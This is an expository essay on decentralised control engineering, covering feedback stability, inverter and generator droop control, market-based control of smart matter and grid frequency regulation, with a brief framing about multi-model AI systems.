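# Control Without a Central Controller: Engineering Cases and Their Lessons for Multi-Component AI

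## Feedback, stability and what it means to have no central controller

Control engineering studies how to keep a system behaving as intended despite disturbances. In the textbook arrangement, one controller receives every measurement and sets every action. Many large systems have no such controller. Power stations, solar installations and traffic lights respond to local conditions, and the whole system often stays stable although no part measures or models all of it, but sometimes it becomes unstable even though every part works exactly as specified. AI developers face a version of this problem because they now build systems from many interacting models, whose collective behaviour is hard to predict from the individual models. The engineering cases are older and better understood, and they all depend on feedback loops.

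### The feedback loop

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting on the dial and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature, the thermostat measures it again, and the cycle repeats. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards institute, describes the general form of this loop. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller turns the measurement and a target value into a command, and an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out the command. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a room, a chemical reactor or a computer network.

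Gain is how strongly an output responds to an input. A controller that opens a valve by 10% for each degree of error has twice the gain of one that opens it by 5%. Delay is the time between a change in the plant and the arrival of the response. Stability means that disturbances die out, or at least stay bounded. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which accompanies a control textbook, says that feedback makes systems robust to uncertainty but can also cause instability and feed sensor noise into the plant. Instability comes mostly from high gain combined with delay, because the controller then makes strong corrections for a state that has already passed, and overshoots.

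### One controller, then five

Suppose an error x grows by 10% at each time step if nothing acts on it. A controller measures the error and subtracts half of it:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.5x(t) = 0.6x(t)

The loop is now stable because each step multiplies the error by 0.6, so an error of 10 falls to 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2.

Suppose n identical controllers now act on the same error. Each measures x and subtracts half of it, without any information about the others. Their corrections add up, so the factor becomes 1.1 − 0.5n.

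| Controllers | Factor per step | An error of 10 over the next four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 11, 12.1, 13.3, 14.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6, 3.6, 2.2, 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −4, 1.6, −0.64, 0.26 |
| 4 | −0.9 | −9, 8.1, −7.3, 6.6 |
| 5 | −1.4 | −14, 19.6, −27.4, 38.4 |

Adding a second controller helps a great deal. With three or more, the combined correction is larger than the error, so the error changes sign at every step. Four controllers still reduce the error, but slowly and with large swings. With five, the error grows by 40% per step, which is much worse than having no controller at all.

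The problem is the total gain of 2.5, which is a property of the group. None of the five is faulty, and each would pass a test on its own.

If each of the n controllers has gain k, the error shrinks only when nk is between 0.1 and 2.1, so a designer who knows n can choose a safe k. With k = 0.02, the system works for groups of 6 to 104 controllers. With 105, the error flips sign at each step without shrinking, and with more than 105 it grows. Four controllers are too weak to stop the original 10% growth. For any k, the largest workable group is less than 21 times the smallest. Delay narrows the workable range further. If measurements are one step old, two controllers with gain 0.5 are enough to keep the error oscillating forever.

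### The same arithmetic in solar inverters

An inverter connects solar panels to the grid. It can also shift the local voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating-current flow that delivers no net energy. Under the usual rule, called droop control, each inverter measures the voltage at its own connection point and adjusts its reactive power in proportion to the deviation from a reference value. The slope of that response is called the gain.

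Singhal, Ajjarapu and colleagues (2017), in *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration*, derived a condition under which a network of such inverters is stable. Write m for the slope of inverter i, and a(i,j) for the change in voltage at i per unit of reactive power from inverter j. The network is stable if, for every i,

m(i) × [ |a(i,1)| + |a(i,2)| + … + |a(i,N)| ] < 1

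The sum runs over all N inverters, so the safe slope for one depends on how many others there are and where they are located. The condition is sufficient but somewhat conservative, so a network that violates it may still be stable. For n identical inverters at a single point, the condition becomes exact and reduces to nma < 1, which resembles the worked example.

Low slopes leave much of a disturbance uncorrected. In that single-point case, a disturbance of size D settles at D/(1 + nma), according to Singhal and colleagues' formula for the remaining error. Since nma must stay below 1, a stable group under the plain droop rule removes less than half of any disturbance. Their simulation of a four-node network shows problems with both low and high slopes. With a slope of 1, the voltage stayed within limits until the supply voltage at the substation rose from 1.03 to 1.05 times its nominal value,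 and then exceeded them. With a slope of 6, the plain rule was always unstable. A smoothed variant was stable at first, but it began to oscillate when a cloud left the inverter more capacity for reactive power, which steepened its slope, or when a switch connected another node.

*Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025) notes that inverters whose response curves satisfy IEEE 1547-2018, the standard for connecting such equipment to the grid, can still cause oscillation or even voltage collapse if the slopes are steep and the response is unfiltered. *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015) concludes that droop control is more likely to be unstable in large distribution systems. In *Impact Assessment of Heterogeneous Grid Support Functions in Smart Inverter Deployments*, Krishnan, Aftab and colleagues (2026) examine inverters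 that follow different rules on the same network, where uncoordinated modes can work against each other as installations multiply. Most of this evidence comes from analysis and simulation, which establish that the mechanism is real but provide little information about how often it causes trouble in the field.

### Who measures what, and who acts

In *Advances and Open Problems on the Control of Large Scale Systems* (1978), Michael Athans, who directed MIT's Electronic Systems Laboratory, used a grid of city streets to explain the possible arrangements. The measurements are the queues of cars at each junction, and the actions are the timings of the lights.

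Under central control, one computer receives every queue length and sets every light. Under decentralised control, a separate controller at each junction measures its own queues and sets its own lights, and no controller is in charge of the rest. Distributed control adds communication, so each controller also receives queue lengths from neighbouring junctions. In a hierarchical system, a coordinator might oversee a dozen neighbouring junctions, and a higher coordinator may oversee several such groups.

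Usage of "decentralised" and "distributed" varies, so readers have to check what each paper means by them. Van Schuppen, Boutin and colleagues observed in *Control of Distributed Systems* (2011) that no standard classification existed, and used "distributed control" for controllers that do not communicate. *Decentralized Design and Plug-and-Play Distributed Control for Linear Multi-Channel Systems* (2020) makes the same distinction as the traffic example, where decentralised controllers do not communicate and distributed ones communicate with their neighbours.

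A hierarchical system can be centralised in practice if its coordinator receives enough information. An earlier survey, *Survey of Decentralized Control Methods* (Athans, 1975), considers a coordinator that has a model of the whole plant and receives all local measurements and actions instantly and without error. Its best policy is to cancel the local controllers' actions and substitute its own commands, which makes the system centralised. Restricting the local controllers to reporting only their actions does not prevent this if the reports are perfectly accurate. A controller whose correct action is 1.234 can send 1.23400…006789, where the last digits encode its recent measurements 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the coordinator can recover all the information and take over again. This encoding is impractical, but it shows that dividing a system into separate controllers on a diagram does not make it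 decentralised. Delay, noise or limited capacity in the links has to keep the coordinator from receiving all the local information. One scheme that meets this condition is periodic coordination, in which the coordinator hears from the local controllers only once a month, say, then corrects their estimates and revises their directives and incentives.

Despite its name, a "distributed control system", of the kind that runs oil refineries and water treatment works, is hierarchical control in the vocabulary above. NIST describes it as a centralised supervisory loop over a group of local controllers. The supervisor sends target values down and requests data back, and each local controller runs its own piece of the process. "Distributed" refers to the hardware, and distributing it reduces the effect of a single fault on the rest of the plant.

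One of the usual reasons for dividing control is to limit the damage from a fault, since everything fails if a sole controller does. Communicating with a central controller can also take too long. Singhal and colleagues note that clouds change solar output within seconds, while a central optimiser must first collect data from every inverter and solve a large problem, often with an unreliable map of the network. Coordination also uses up capacity. According to Athans, the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, used about 70% of its resources for control traffic and only about 30% for the information its users wanted to send. Size is another reason. Bakule and Lunze point out in *Decentralized Design of Feedback Control for Large-Scale Systems* that the computation needed to analyse and design a system grows faster than the system does.

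Engineers give up some performance to get these advantages. IEEE's overview *Decentralized control* describes the choice as this trade-off, and Athans said more bluntly that the truly optimal structures are, in theory, fully centralised. A central controller with perfect links could always imitate the separate controllers, so it would never do worse. Real links are imperfect, so this guarantee may not hold in practice.

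### Owning a part and sharing an action

In the traffic grid, each controller runs a separate part of the plant, one junction and its lights, so each new controller comes with a new junction. In the worked example, all the controllers act on the same quantity and the plant receives the sum of their outputs, so adding a controller that responds to the shared error only raises the gain. Solar inverters fall somewhere between these cases, because each controls its own output but all of them affect a shared voltage.

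When several controllers decide one action, the rule that combines their outputs matters as much as the controllers do. Suppose a device averages the outputs of n controllers before they reach the plant. For any n, the total gain is then 0.5 and the error shrinks by the factor 0.6. The designer no longer needs to know n, but every command must now pass through the averaging device, and if it fails, the whole group stops working.

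Actuators can share an action without such a device. *Cooperative Control of Parallel Actuators for Linear Robust Output Regulation* (2026) studies several actuators that jointly supply one plant input, as when power converters feed the same circuit. The actuators must hold the output at its target and divide the work equally, and the proposed distributed control law achieves both. One limitation the paper finds in two earlier frameworks is that their design procedures depend on the number of actuators, so the n of the worked example also causes difficulty in practice.

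"Committee control" is a convenient label, not an established engineering term, for several controllers that decide the same action, with a rule that averages their outputs, takes bids or counts votes. The nearest phrases in the older literature are "multiple control systems" and "multi-controller configuration", which both appear in titles on reliable control that Bakule and Lunze cite. Athans reported in 1978 that designers often installed sensors and actuators in threes and used a majority vote to find the one that had failed, which was effective but expensive. Overlapping responsibilities are a problem without a combining rule. *Decentralized Design and Plug-and-Play Distributed Control for Linear Multi-Channel Systems* notes that controllers that cannot communicate have no way to resolve conflicts between them.

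### What the parts know and what the designers knew

Run-time knowledge is the information a component has while it operates, which consists of its own measurements and any messages it receives. Design-time knowledge is what the designers knew when they set its rules. A system can have very little run-time knowledge and a great deal of design-time knowledge. In the worked example, a designer who knows there will be ten controllers can give each a gain of 0.11, and together they cancel the whole error in a single step. Each controller needs no information about the other nine, because the designer used the number of controllers to set the gain.

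Bakule and Lunze distinguish more finely between decentralising the control law, the design process and the hardware, which engineers can do in any combination. One team may start from a model of the entire plant, derive separate controllers from it and run them all on a single microprocessor. Another may tune each controller to its own subsystem, with no information about how the subsystems interact, and install it on its own device. The control law has no central controller in either case, but only the first team designed it with an understanding of the whole plant.

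Athans concluded that designing separate controllers together, for the system as a whole, takes more computation in advance than designing a central controller. He added in a later paper that it leaves less computation to be done in real time. Designing each part's controller in isolation is easier, and it can work when the parts interact weakly, because feedback corrects for a neighbour's influence as it would for any other disturbance. As the interaction strengthens, performance deteriorates and the whole system may become unstable.

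Design-time knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer can compute a safe slope for each solar inverter from the network's sensitivities, but those sensitivities change with cloud, load and switching. To address this, Singhal and colleagues moved part of the designer's task into the device. In their scheme, a fast inner loop responds to the voltage while a slower outer loop adjusts the slope and the offset, using only measurements from the inverter's own connection point. The outer loop makes changes only after the inner loop has settled, because otherwise each would keep reacting to the other's changes.

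## A row of inverted pendulums balanced by separate controllers

Controllers that each hold up their own piece of an unstable structure have an easier job than the five in the worked example. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) studied such a case in 1996 and 1997 as part of their work on smart matter, their name for materials embedded with many tiny sensors, computers and actuators. For example, a beam buckles under a heavy enough load, but weak forces can keep it straight if they act while the bend is still very small. The beam can then carry more than it could on its own.

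In *Controlling Smart Matter* (2018), Hogg and Huberman compared several ways of organising the controllers. In *Power Markets for Controlling Smart Matter* (2017), Guenther, Hogg and Huberman coordinated the controllers through a simulated market. Both dates refer to online copies, which appeared long after the research was done.

### The chain and its springs

Imagine a row of pendulums balanced upside down, with a spring between each pair of neighbours and a wall at either end. Guenther and colleagues reduce this to a chain of n masses of one unit each. If x(i) is the displacement of mass i from upright and v(i) is its velocity, then

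acceleration of mass i = k[x(i−1) − x(i)] + k[x(i+1) − x(i)] + f x(i) − g v(i) + H(i)

The first two terms are the pulls of the springs of stiffness k on either side. The term f x(i) pushes a mass harder the further it leans, as gravity does to an inverted pendulum. The damping term −g v(i) slows the motion, and H(i) is the force from the mass's own actuator. The walls do not move, so x(0) and x(n+1) are zero.

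The simplest controller measures only the displacement x(i) of its own mass and pushes back with a proportional force H(i) = −c x(i), where c is the gain. The papers call such controllers agents, although each one just evaluates a short formula.

Any displacement of the chain is a sum of modes, which are patterns that keep their shape as they grow or shrink. In the first mode all the masses lean the same way, most strongly in the middle, and the chain forms a single arch. The second mode has two arches on opposite sides, and the highest mode is a zigzag. For mode m, the net push away from upright per unit of displacement is

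f − c − 2k(1 − cos(mπ/(n+1)))

This number is the mode's eigenvalue, and the mode grows if it is positive. The spring term is smallest for the first mode, so a gain that holds the first mode holds all the others too. This gives Hogg and Huberman's stability condition:

c ≥ f − 2k(1 − cos(π/(n+1)))

The published simulation uses n = 27, k = 1 and f = 0.2. Without control, the first four modes grow, and the single arch doubles in size about every 1.8 time units. The spring term for that arch is only 0.013, so the gain must be at least 0.187 to meet the condition, and Guenther and colleagues used 0.2.

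The springs help because they resist differences between neighbours. In a zigzag, every spring stretches a lot and pulls the masses back strongly. In the single arch, neighbours lean by almost the same amount, so the springs barely stretch and exert little force. Longer chains have flatter arches, so the springs help them less. With these values of k and f, a chain of five masses stands up without any control. A chain of six needs a gain of about 0.002, a chain of 27 needs 0.187, and no chain needs more than 0.2.

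A gain equal to f is therefore enough for any number of masses and any spring stiffness, and a controller that uses it needs no information about n, k or the other masses. Adding a controller does not make the row less stable, because each new controller has its own mass to hold. The springs cannot make it less stable either, because stretching them takes energy, which is the basis of a more general stability argument.

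Although the controllers use almost no information at run time, the designers still had to measure or guess f, the one number that matters, and build it into all of them. With a gain of 0.2, the 27-mass chain stays stable only if f is below about 0.213, so underestimating f by 7% would let it fall. A cautious designer could choose a much higher gain, though weak actuators and delays limit how high it can be.

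### A market for power

Weak actuators are easier to make, so Guenther and colleagues asked what happens when power is scarce. They set the force of each actuator equal to the power it receives and distributed the power through a market. The "buying" and "selling" are calculations that the simulation repeats as the chain moves.

Each actuator has an amount of money w(i). Its demand for power P at price p comes from maximising a utility function,

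U = −pP²/(2w(i)) + bP|x(i)|

The first term makes spending costly, especially for an actuator with little money. The second rewards it for pushing when its mass has moved far from upright, and the constant b sets the balance between the two. The maximum is at

P(i) = b|x(i)|w(i)/p

There are also n producers, whose cost of supplying power P is P²/(2a). A producer maximises its profit by supplying ap, so the total supply is nap. Setting total demand equal to total supply gives the clearing price:

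p = √[ (b/(na)) × (|x(1)|w(1) + … + |x(n)|w(n)) ]

Each actuator then pushes against its own displacement with the power it has bought. It pays pP(i), and the market returns all the payments to the actuators in equal shares. Money therefore moves from actuators that use more power than average to those that use less, and the total stays the same. If the available power has a hard limit, the price rises until demand fits within it.

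In the simulation, every actuator started with 50 units of money, with a set to 0.05 and b to 0.001. The middle mass started at a displacement of 1 and the others at zero. The first clearing price was therefore about 0.19, and the middle actuator received a power of about 0.26.

Guenther and colleagues compared this market with two versions of the local controller. In one, each actuator had a separate supply with a maximum of 0.012. In the other, all 27 shared a pool of 27 × 0.012 = 0.324, and the scheme reduced every request by the same factor if the total exceeded the pool. The market had the same total supply and reached that limit several times, but it stabilized the chain and reduced the average displacement, which kept growing under both local schemes.

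In a second test, they raised the maximum to 0.015 per actuator, enough for the pooled local scheme to keep an undamaged chain stable. After they switched off the middle actuator at time 10, the market still kept the chain stable, but the local scheme did not.

### What the market added

Guenther and colleagues' equations suggest that these results arise because the market divides power in proportion to displacement, as the pooled local scheme does. An actuator spends a fraction b|x(i)| of its money per time unit, so even one whose mass stayed at a displacement of 1 would spend at most 2% of it in the 20 time units of the first comparison. The actuators' wealth therefore stays nearly equal throughout. This explanation is less interesting than the one Guenther and colleagues give, which is that the market concentrates power where the chain needs it most.

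The two schemes differ in overall gain. If S is the sum of the absolute displacements, the published constants give the market a force per unit of displacement of about 0.26/√S until it reaches the power limit. This is above the local controller's 0.2 until S reaches about 1.6, beyond which both schemes are at the limit and behave almost identically. The market was therefore in effect a local controller with a higher gain for small disturbances, compared with one whose gain of 0.2 was barely above the threshold of 0.187.

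The actuator failure has a similar explanation. The stability condition assumes that all 27 actuators work. Without the middle one, the required gain for the rest rises to about 0.208. Even with unlimited power, a local controller with a gain of 0.2 would then fail to stabilize the chain, though a gain of 0.21 would be enough. The published comparison did not include a higher local gain, so it provides little evidence that a market is more robust than a well-chosen fixed rule.

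The paper argues that one starting condition is enough to test stability if it contains every mode. It claims that displacing the middle mass does this, but that start does not excite the second and fourth modes, which are unstable without control and zero at the middle of the chain. This is probably harmless here because a proportional force that holds the first mode also holds those two. The power limit is a bigger problem because the system is no longer linear once actuators reach their limits, so success against one push does not establish success against a push twice as large.

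The market's control rule also depends on information from the whole chain. Each actuator uses only its own displacement and the price, but the price depends on the displacement and wealth of every mass. Like the prices in some theories of data networks, it is a shared signal that something has to compute. Guenther and colleagues assume a mechanism that finds the equilibrium quickly, and mention a central auction or trades between pairs of controllers as possibilities. A central auction would make the whole system depend on a single component again.

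The paper presents the market's need for relatively little knowledge of the system as a strength, but concedes that the market "suffers from the lack of a high level explanation for its global behavior". The linear local rule has such an explanation in its stability condition, which a designer can check before building anything. The paper gives no equivalent for the market. The constants a and b, together with the initial wealth, set the market's gain, and a designer would need to know f here as well to be sure that this gain was high enough.

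*Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011), a 1999 study that also carries the later date, similarly re-examined another market from Xerox PARC. Huberman and Scott Clearwater had used an auction to distribute cold air in an office building and reported that it did better than conventional control. Ygge and Akkermans simulated 100 offices along a shared air pipe. When cold air was scarce and each office had an independent controller, the offices near the inlet got the air they needed and those at the far end overheated. The auction reduced the spread in temperatures at least tenfold, which confirmed the original claim.

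They then removed parts of the market one at a time. Removing the influence of money made no difference, nor did replacing the bids with fixed prices. Removing the auction altogether made the result about ten times better, partly because the measure ignored the average temperature, so a solution that let the whole building warm up scored well. The advantage came from the bid formulas, which contained the average temperature and average target of the whole building. The independent controllers did not receive these averages.

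A conventional controller with the same averages also did about ten times better than the auction. At each step it adjusted an office's cooling by

β × (the office's deviation from its target − the average deviation)

where β is the gain. Ygge and Akkermans went on to design a second market, in which each office submits a demand curve based only on its own temperature. They proved that its clearing price produces the same adjustments as this controller, as long as no office reaches the limits of its cooling. A price can therefore take the place of broadcasting the averages. It gives an office no better information than the averages would, and the saving is in communication and in how easily offices can join or leave.

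### How much information each controller needs

Hogg and Huberman posed the question more generally for a chain in which the first two modes are unstable and each controller can receive displacements from some of the others. A control matrix describes any such arrangement. Its entry in row i and column j is how strongly actuator i responds to the displacement of mass j. They measured control effort as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and compared the smallest matrices that keep the chain upright.

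| Organisation | What each controller uses | Control effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The displacement of every mass | Lowest |
| Multihierarchy | Averages over larger and larger groups centred on its own mass | Slightly lower than the hierarchy |
| Hierarchy | Averages over its own group, the group above that, and so on | Between global and local |
| Local | Its own displacement | Highest |

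All four need the same minimum gain against the first mode. The global controllers can compute how much of the displacement belongs to the two unstable modes and push only against those. A local controller cannot distinguish the modes, so it also pushes against patterns that would die out anyway. As a result, local control needs √(n/2) times the effort of global control by this measure, which is twice as much for 8 masses and eight times as much for 128. When a disturbance contains only the unstable modes, local and global control exert exactly the same forces.

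A hierarchy divides the chain into fixed groups, so neighbouring masses can be separated by a group boundary. In a chain of 27 with groups of three, for example, masses 9 and 10 have no group in common below the top level. The multihierarchy removes these boundaries by giving each controller its own set of groups. When Hogg and Huberman displaced masses 7 to 13, the controllers further from the peak of the displacement pushed harder under the multihierarchy than under the plain hierarchy, because they received better information about the displacement.

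Controllers might also learn which displacements to respond to. In 1997, Guenther, Hogg and Huberman, in *Learning in Multiagent Control of Smart Matter*, started from a purely local control matrix and repeatedly changed a small region of it at random, keeping a change if it reduced the total power used. After 1,500 rounds the power had fallen to 0.16, less than a third of its initial value and less than half of the 0.38 that a global model of the first mode required. The learning relied on a system-wide score, since every round compared the power use of the entire chain over 25 time units. The selection rule also did not check whether the result would remain stable beyond that period.

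### Errors and delays

Real sensors and actuators are imperfect, so the actual control matrix is the ideal one plus a matrix of errors. Hogg and Huberman used random matrix theory to study how much these errors can raise the largest eigenvalue, which must not become positive.

With global control every entry can contain an error. If the errors are symmetric, with a positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest eigenvalue of an N × N error matrix is on average

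(N − 1)μ + σ²/μ

Under local control, errors appear only on the diagonal, so the largest eigenvalue is the largest of those N errors. For normally distributed errors, it exceeds their mean by roughly σ√(2 ln N). With μ and σ both equal to 0.01, the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix is 0.27 for 27 masses and 10 for 1,000, while that of the diagonal matrix is about 0.04 and 0.05. With a full matrix, a large enough system will exceed any fixed safety margin. Hierarchies fall in between, and whether they remain stable as they grow depends on how quickly a controller's influence declines with distance.

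Much of the difference comes from assuming that the errors have a positive mean, which makes them reinforce each other. For unbiased symmetric errors, the standard result is growth of about 2σ√N, which is slower than with a positive mean but still faster than in the diagonal case.

Hogg and Huberman's own example contradicts the general argument. They simulated a chain of 8 masses with unbiased errors proportional to the matrix entries, using 1,000 random samples, and local control was the most sensitive of the four organisations. They attribute this to its larger entries. The general argument compares matrices with errors of equal size, but a local controller needs larger entries to do the same job, so its proportional errors are also larger. In the global matrix, the individual entries also become smaller as the chain grows. The random-matrix result is therefore a reason for caution about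 dense connections between many imperfect parts, but it does not establish that local control is generally more robust.

Local control does have a clear advantage in that errors in its diagonal matrix leave the matrix symmetric. Errors in the full matrix used for global control can make it asymmetric, and a stable asymmetric system may greatly amplify a disturbance before it dies out. In one simulation with global control, an initial displacement of 0.05 grew to about 1.5 and then slowly decayed. By then, a real structure might have broken, or its actuators might have reached their limits.

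Delay sets an upper limit on the gain. Hogg and Huberman found that, for short delays, the gain times the delay must be less than the damping. Since the gain also has a minimum, no gain works if the delay is long enough. In their chain of 8 masses with f = 0.8 and damping of 0.1, the gain had to be at least 0.679, and no gain worked once the delay exceeded 0.147 time units. In the 27-mass chain, a gain of 0.2 with the same damping allows a delay of about half a time unit. The power market would probably have trouble with delay, because its gain of 0.26/√S rises without limit as the chain approaches upright. With any delay, the chain would probably keep trembling around the balance point.

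### Dampers and air jets

*Experimental Validation of Market-Based Control Using Wireless Sensor and Actuator Networks* (Swartz, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes a test of a market on a six-storey steel frame on a shaking table in Taipei. Dampers between the floors contained a fluid whose resistance changes with electric current. A wireless device on each floor measured acceleration, estimated displacement and velocity, and calculated a demand for control power. It broadcast that demand to the other devices, and each device then computed the price itself. This removes the central auctioneer, but makes each device depend on broadcasts from all the others.

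The table reproduced the 1940 El Centro earthquake, scaled to a peak acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. With good settings the market reduced the sideways movement between floors, but the reduction depended heavily on a constant that converts price into force. Performance generally improved as Swartz and colleagues raised the constant from 4 to 20, then got worse at 30. At very low values the peak movement was larger than with no control. Performance also depended on the controllers' initial wealth, because during the strongest shaking the price rose so high that controllers with little money could not buy power when they needed it most.

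This is useful evidence that a market can run in real time on cheap wireless hardware. It is much weaker evidence that a market could keep an unstable structure upright, because these dampers can only absorb energy and cannot push the frame over. Swartz and colleagues relied on that property for stability and recommended a full stability analysis, particularly for other kinds of actuator. Markets also remain a design for controlling building climate. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US describes one in which heating and cooling equipment bids for energy and adjusts its consumption to the clearing price.

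The other main application at Xerox was a table of air jets that supports and moves a sheet of paper without touching it. While the prototype was still in development, *Market-based control of active surfaces* (Berlin, Hogg and Jackson, 1998) compared a market with a near-optimal controller derived from a model of the system. Simple local controllers acted as the buyers and the jets as the sellers. The market performed nearly as well as the model-based controller, and better when the target position changed suddenly.

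A market for thousands of jets must find its price very quickly. In the patent *Learning systems and methods for market-based control of smart matter*, an auctioneer collects the bids and finds the price. In another patent, *Distributed control of non-linear coupled systems with a single output*, Jackson, Biegelsen and colleagues replace the auctioneer with a wire. Buyers add current to the wire, sellers remove it, and the voltage is the price. If a jet fails, less current leaves the wire, the voltage rises, and the remaining jets produce more force. The circuit itself sums the currents, and by the patent's estimate, one wire could connect between 1,000 and 10,000 devices.

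The jets can only be on or off, and each must wait at least 3 milliseconds between changes, so supply rarely matches demand exactly. A capacitor on the wire stores the difference until the jets catch up. The inventors built a sample with three actuators in each direction, far fewer than thousands, and compared its output with a simulation. Even in this design, a global controller calculates the total force and torque that the paper needs, and the market only decides which jets supply them.

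*Constrained optimization based control of real time large-scale systems* (Jackson, Fromherz and colleagues, 2001) describes a working air-jet system with 1,152 actuators and 32,000 sensors. The system used hierarchical optimisation, rather than a market, to divide the work among the jets, and it solved the allocation problem within a 2-millisecond control loop. Fast explicit computation was still practical at that size. Decentralised designs still attract interest, and *Decentralized Control of Distributed Manipulators* (Bessone, Zahadat and Stoy, 2024) reports good fault tolerance for a grid of similar actuators that coordinate by passing information across it.

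## How power stations share load through the grid frequency

Power stations on an alternating-current grid use its frequency as a shared signal to divide the load among themselves within seconds. The markets for smart matter needed an auction, broadcasts or a wire to produce a similar signal, a price that every controller could observe, but the grid frequency comes from the physics of the generators and needs no calculation.

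### Why frequency falls when demand exceeds supply

In most large power stations, steam, gas or water turns a heavy rotor that generates the electricity. The grid frequency, nominally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, is proportional to the speed of these rotors. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes out of the energy of the rotating mass, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. When customers draw less, the rotors speed up. Iowa State University's *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, a set of lecture notes, gives the relation as

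M × (rate of change of Δf) = ΔPm − ΔPL − D × Δf

Here Δf is the frequency's deviation from its nominal value, ΔPm is the change in turbine power, ΔPL is the change in load and M is the inertia of the rotors. The last term accounts for the load's own response, which slightly reduces the imbalance because electric motors draw less power as the frequency falls. Total load appears to drop by about 1% for every 1% drop in frequency, according to the notes.

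Once a disturbance has settled, the frequency deviation is the same throughout an interconnected grid. A power station in Portugal can therefore detect a shortage in Poland from the speed of its own rotor. The speed indicates that the grid as a whole has too little generation, but not where the shortage arose.

### Two governors with different references

Each turbine has a governor, a controller that opens or closes the steam valve or water gate. An isochronous governor keeps adjusting the valve until the frequency is exactly right, which works well for an emergency generator that supplies a building on its own. Two isochronous governors on the same grid cause a problem called hunting because their reference frequencies are never exactly equal, as Overbye explains in *Power System Stability*, a lecture course at Texas A&M University.

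Suppose one governor has a reference of 50.00 Hz and the other, through a small calibration error, 50.01 Hz. If the frequency is 50.005 Hz, the first reduces its turbine's power and the second increases it. If the governors are equally fast, the two changes cancel, so the frequency stays at 50.005 Hz and neither governor reaches its reference. Load keeps moving from the first unit to the second until one of them hits a limit. Delays in real turbines can add hunting, which usually means an oscillation around the target, to this steady drift. Redundant actuators on an aircraft's control surface can work against each other in a similar way.

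Droop control avoids the conflict by accepting a small error in the frequency. Each governor follows the rule

change in power = −(rated power / droop) × (change in frequency / nominal frequency)

A unit's droop is the percentage fall in frequency that would take it from zero to full output, typically 4 or 5%. Solar inverters use the same kind of rule for voltage.

Suppose two units rated at 200 MW and 800 MW, both with a droop of 4%, supply a 50 Hz grid. For each hertz that the frequency falls, the smaller unit adds 200/(0.04 × 50) = 100 MW and the larger one adds 400 MW. If the load rises by 50 MW, the frequency falls by 50/500 = 0.1 Hz, at which point the two units together supply the extra 50 MW. The table compares this case with two variations, ignoring the small contribution from the load.

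| Situation | Change in frequency | 200 MW unit adds | 800 MW unit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units have 4% droop | −0.1 Hz | 10 MW | 40 MW |
| The smaller unit has 2% droop | −0.083 Hz | 16.7 MW | 33.3 MW |
| The larger unit is already at full output | −0.5 Hz | 50 MW | 0 MW |

Neither governor has any information about the other or about the size of the load. The generators share the load in proportion to their size because the designers gave both governors the same droop. The third row shows why grid operators keep spare capacity on many units. NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* (2023), guidance from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, strongly recommends spreading this reserve over many generators of different types, because any one of them may not deliver what operators expect.

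Droop also keeps the effect of calibration errors small. If the smaller unit's reference is 0.01 Hz too high, it produces 0.8 MW more than its share and the larger unit produces 0.8 MW less. With isochronous governors, the same error would shift load until one unit reached its limit.

Adding generators raises the total gain, which was dangerous in the worked example with five controllers. The grid tolerates this because each conventional generator also adds the inertia of its rotor. Ten identical units respond ten times as strongly as one but also have ten times the inertia, so the frequency reacts to the governors about as quickly as it would with one. Solar plants are an exception because they have no rotor. According to Overbye, wind and solar plants in North America also usually run at the maximum power available, so they cannot add more when the frequency falls.

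### The slower central layer

Droop stops the frequency from falling but leaves it too low. In the example, it would stay at 49.9 Hz until something else corrected it. NERC describes governors as automatic and "not driven by a centralized system", and assigns the remaining correction to automatic generation control. In each control area, typically the territory of one grid operator, a central computer performs this control by sending commands to power stations every two to six seconds. Restoring the frequency may take 5 to 15 minutes, sometimes longer. Operators then start other units or change schedules to rebuild the reserves that the first two steps used up.

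The central computer has to work out whether its own area caused the imbalance. Since frequency alone cannot settle that, the computer also measures the power flowing across the area's borders and combines the two in the area control error:

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × Δf

B is an estimate of the area's own response, in megawatts per hertz. Suppose two connected areas, north and south, each have a pair of units like those above, so B is 500 MW per hertz in both. The load in the north rises by 50 MW. The frequency falls by 0.05 Hz, and all four units respond, adding 25 MW in each area. The north now imports an unscheduled 25 MW from the south.

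North: −25 + 500 × (−0.05) = −50 MW

South: +25 + 500 × (−0.05) = 0 MW

The northern computer therefore raises its own generation by 50 MW, and the southern computer only lets its governors return to normal. Each area corrects its own shortage without receiving the other's load measurements. This depends on a good estimate of B, which engineers make when they design the system.

The grid is thus only partly decentralised. Governors act alone for the first few seconds, and a central controller in each area takes over in the following minutes. The difference in speed keeps the two layers from reacting to each other's adjustments, but they can still conflict inside a single power station. NERC warns about plants with a second controller that holds output at a scheduled value. When the frequency falls, the governor raises the output, and the second controller treats the increase as an error and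 removes it. The frequency may then start to fall again before the central layer has replaced the lost response. One remedy is to include the frequency in the second controller's target, so that the target rises when the frequency falls.

### The 50.2 Hz problem

Droop works because each unit responds in proportion to the frequency deviation. German solar installations once followed a rule that used the same signal but made them all respond at once. Döring, a consultant at the energy firm Ecofys, traces the rule to requirements from 2005 and 2006 that made small generators on low-voltage networks switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means surplus power, so switching off was reasonable for any one installation, and solar power was negligible at the time.

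By 2011, about 9 GW of solar capacity could shut down abruptly on a sunny day, according to an Ecofys study cited in BMWi's *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economy ministry. The grid would go from a surplus of power to a large shortage within moments, and operators might have been unable to make up for it. Maslo and Kasembe (2018), in *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit*, modelled this sudden loss as a threat to the whole continental European grid.

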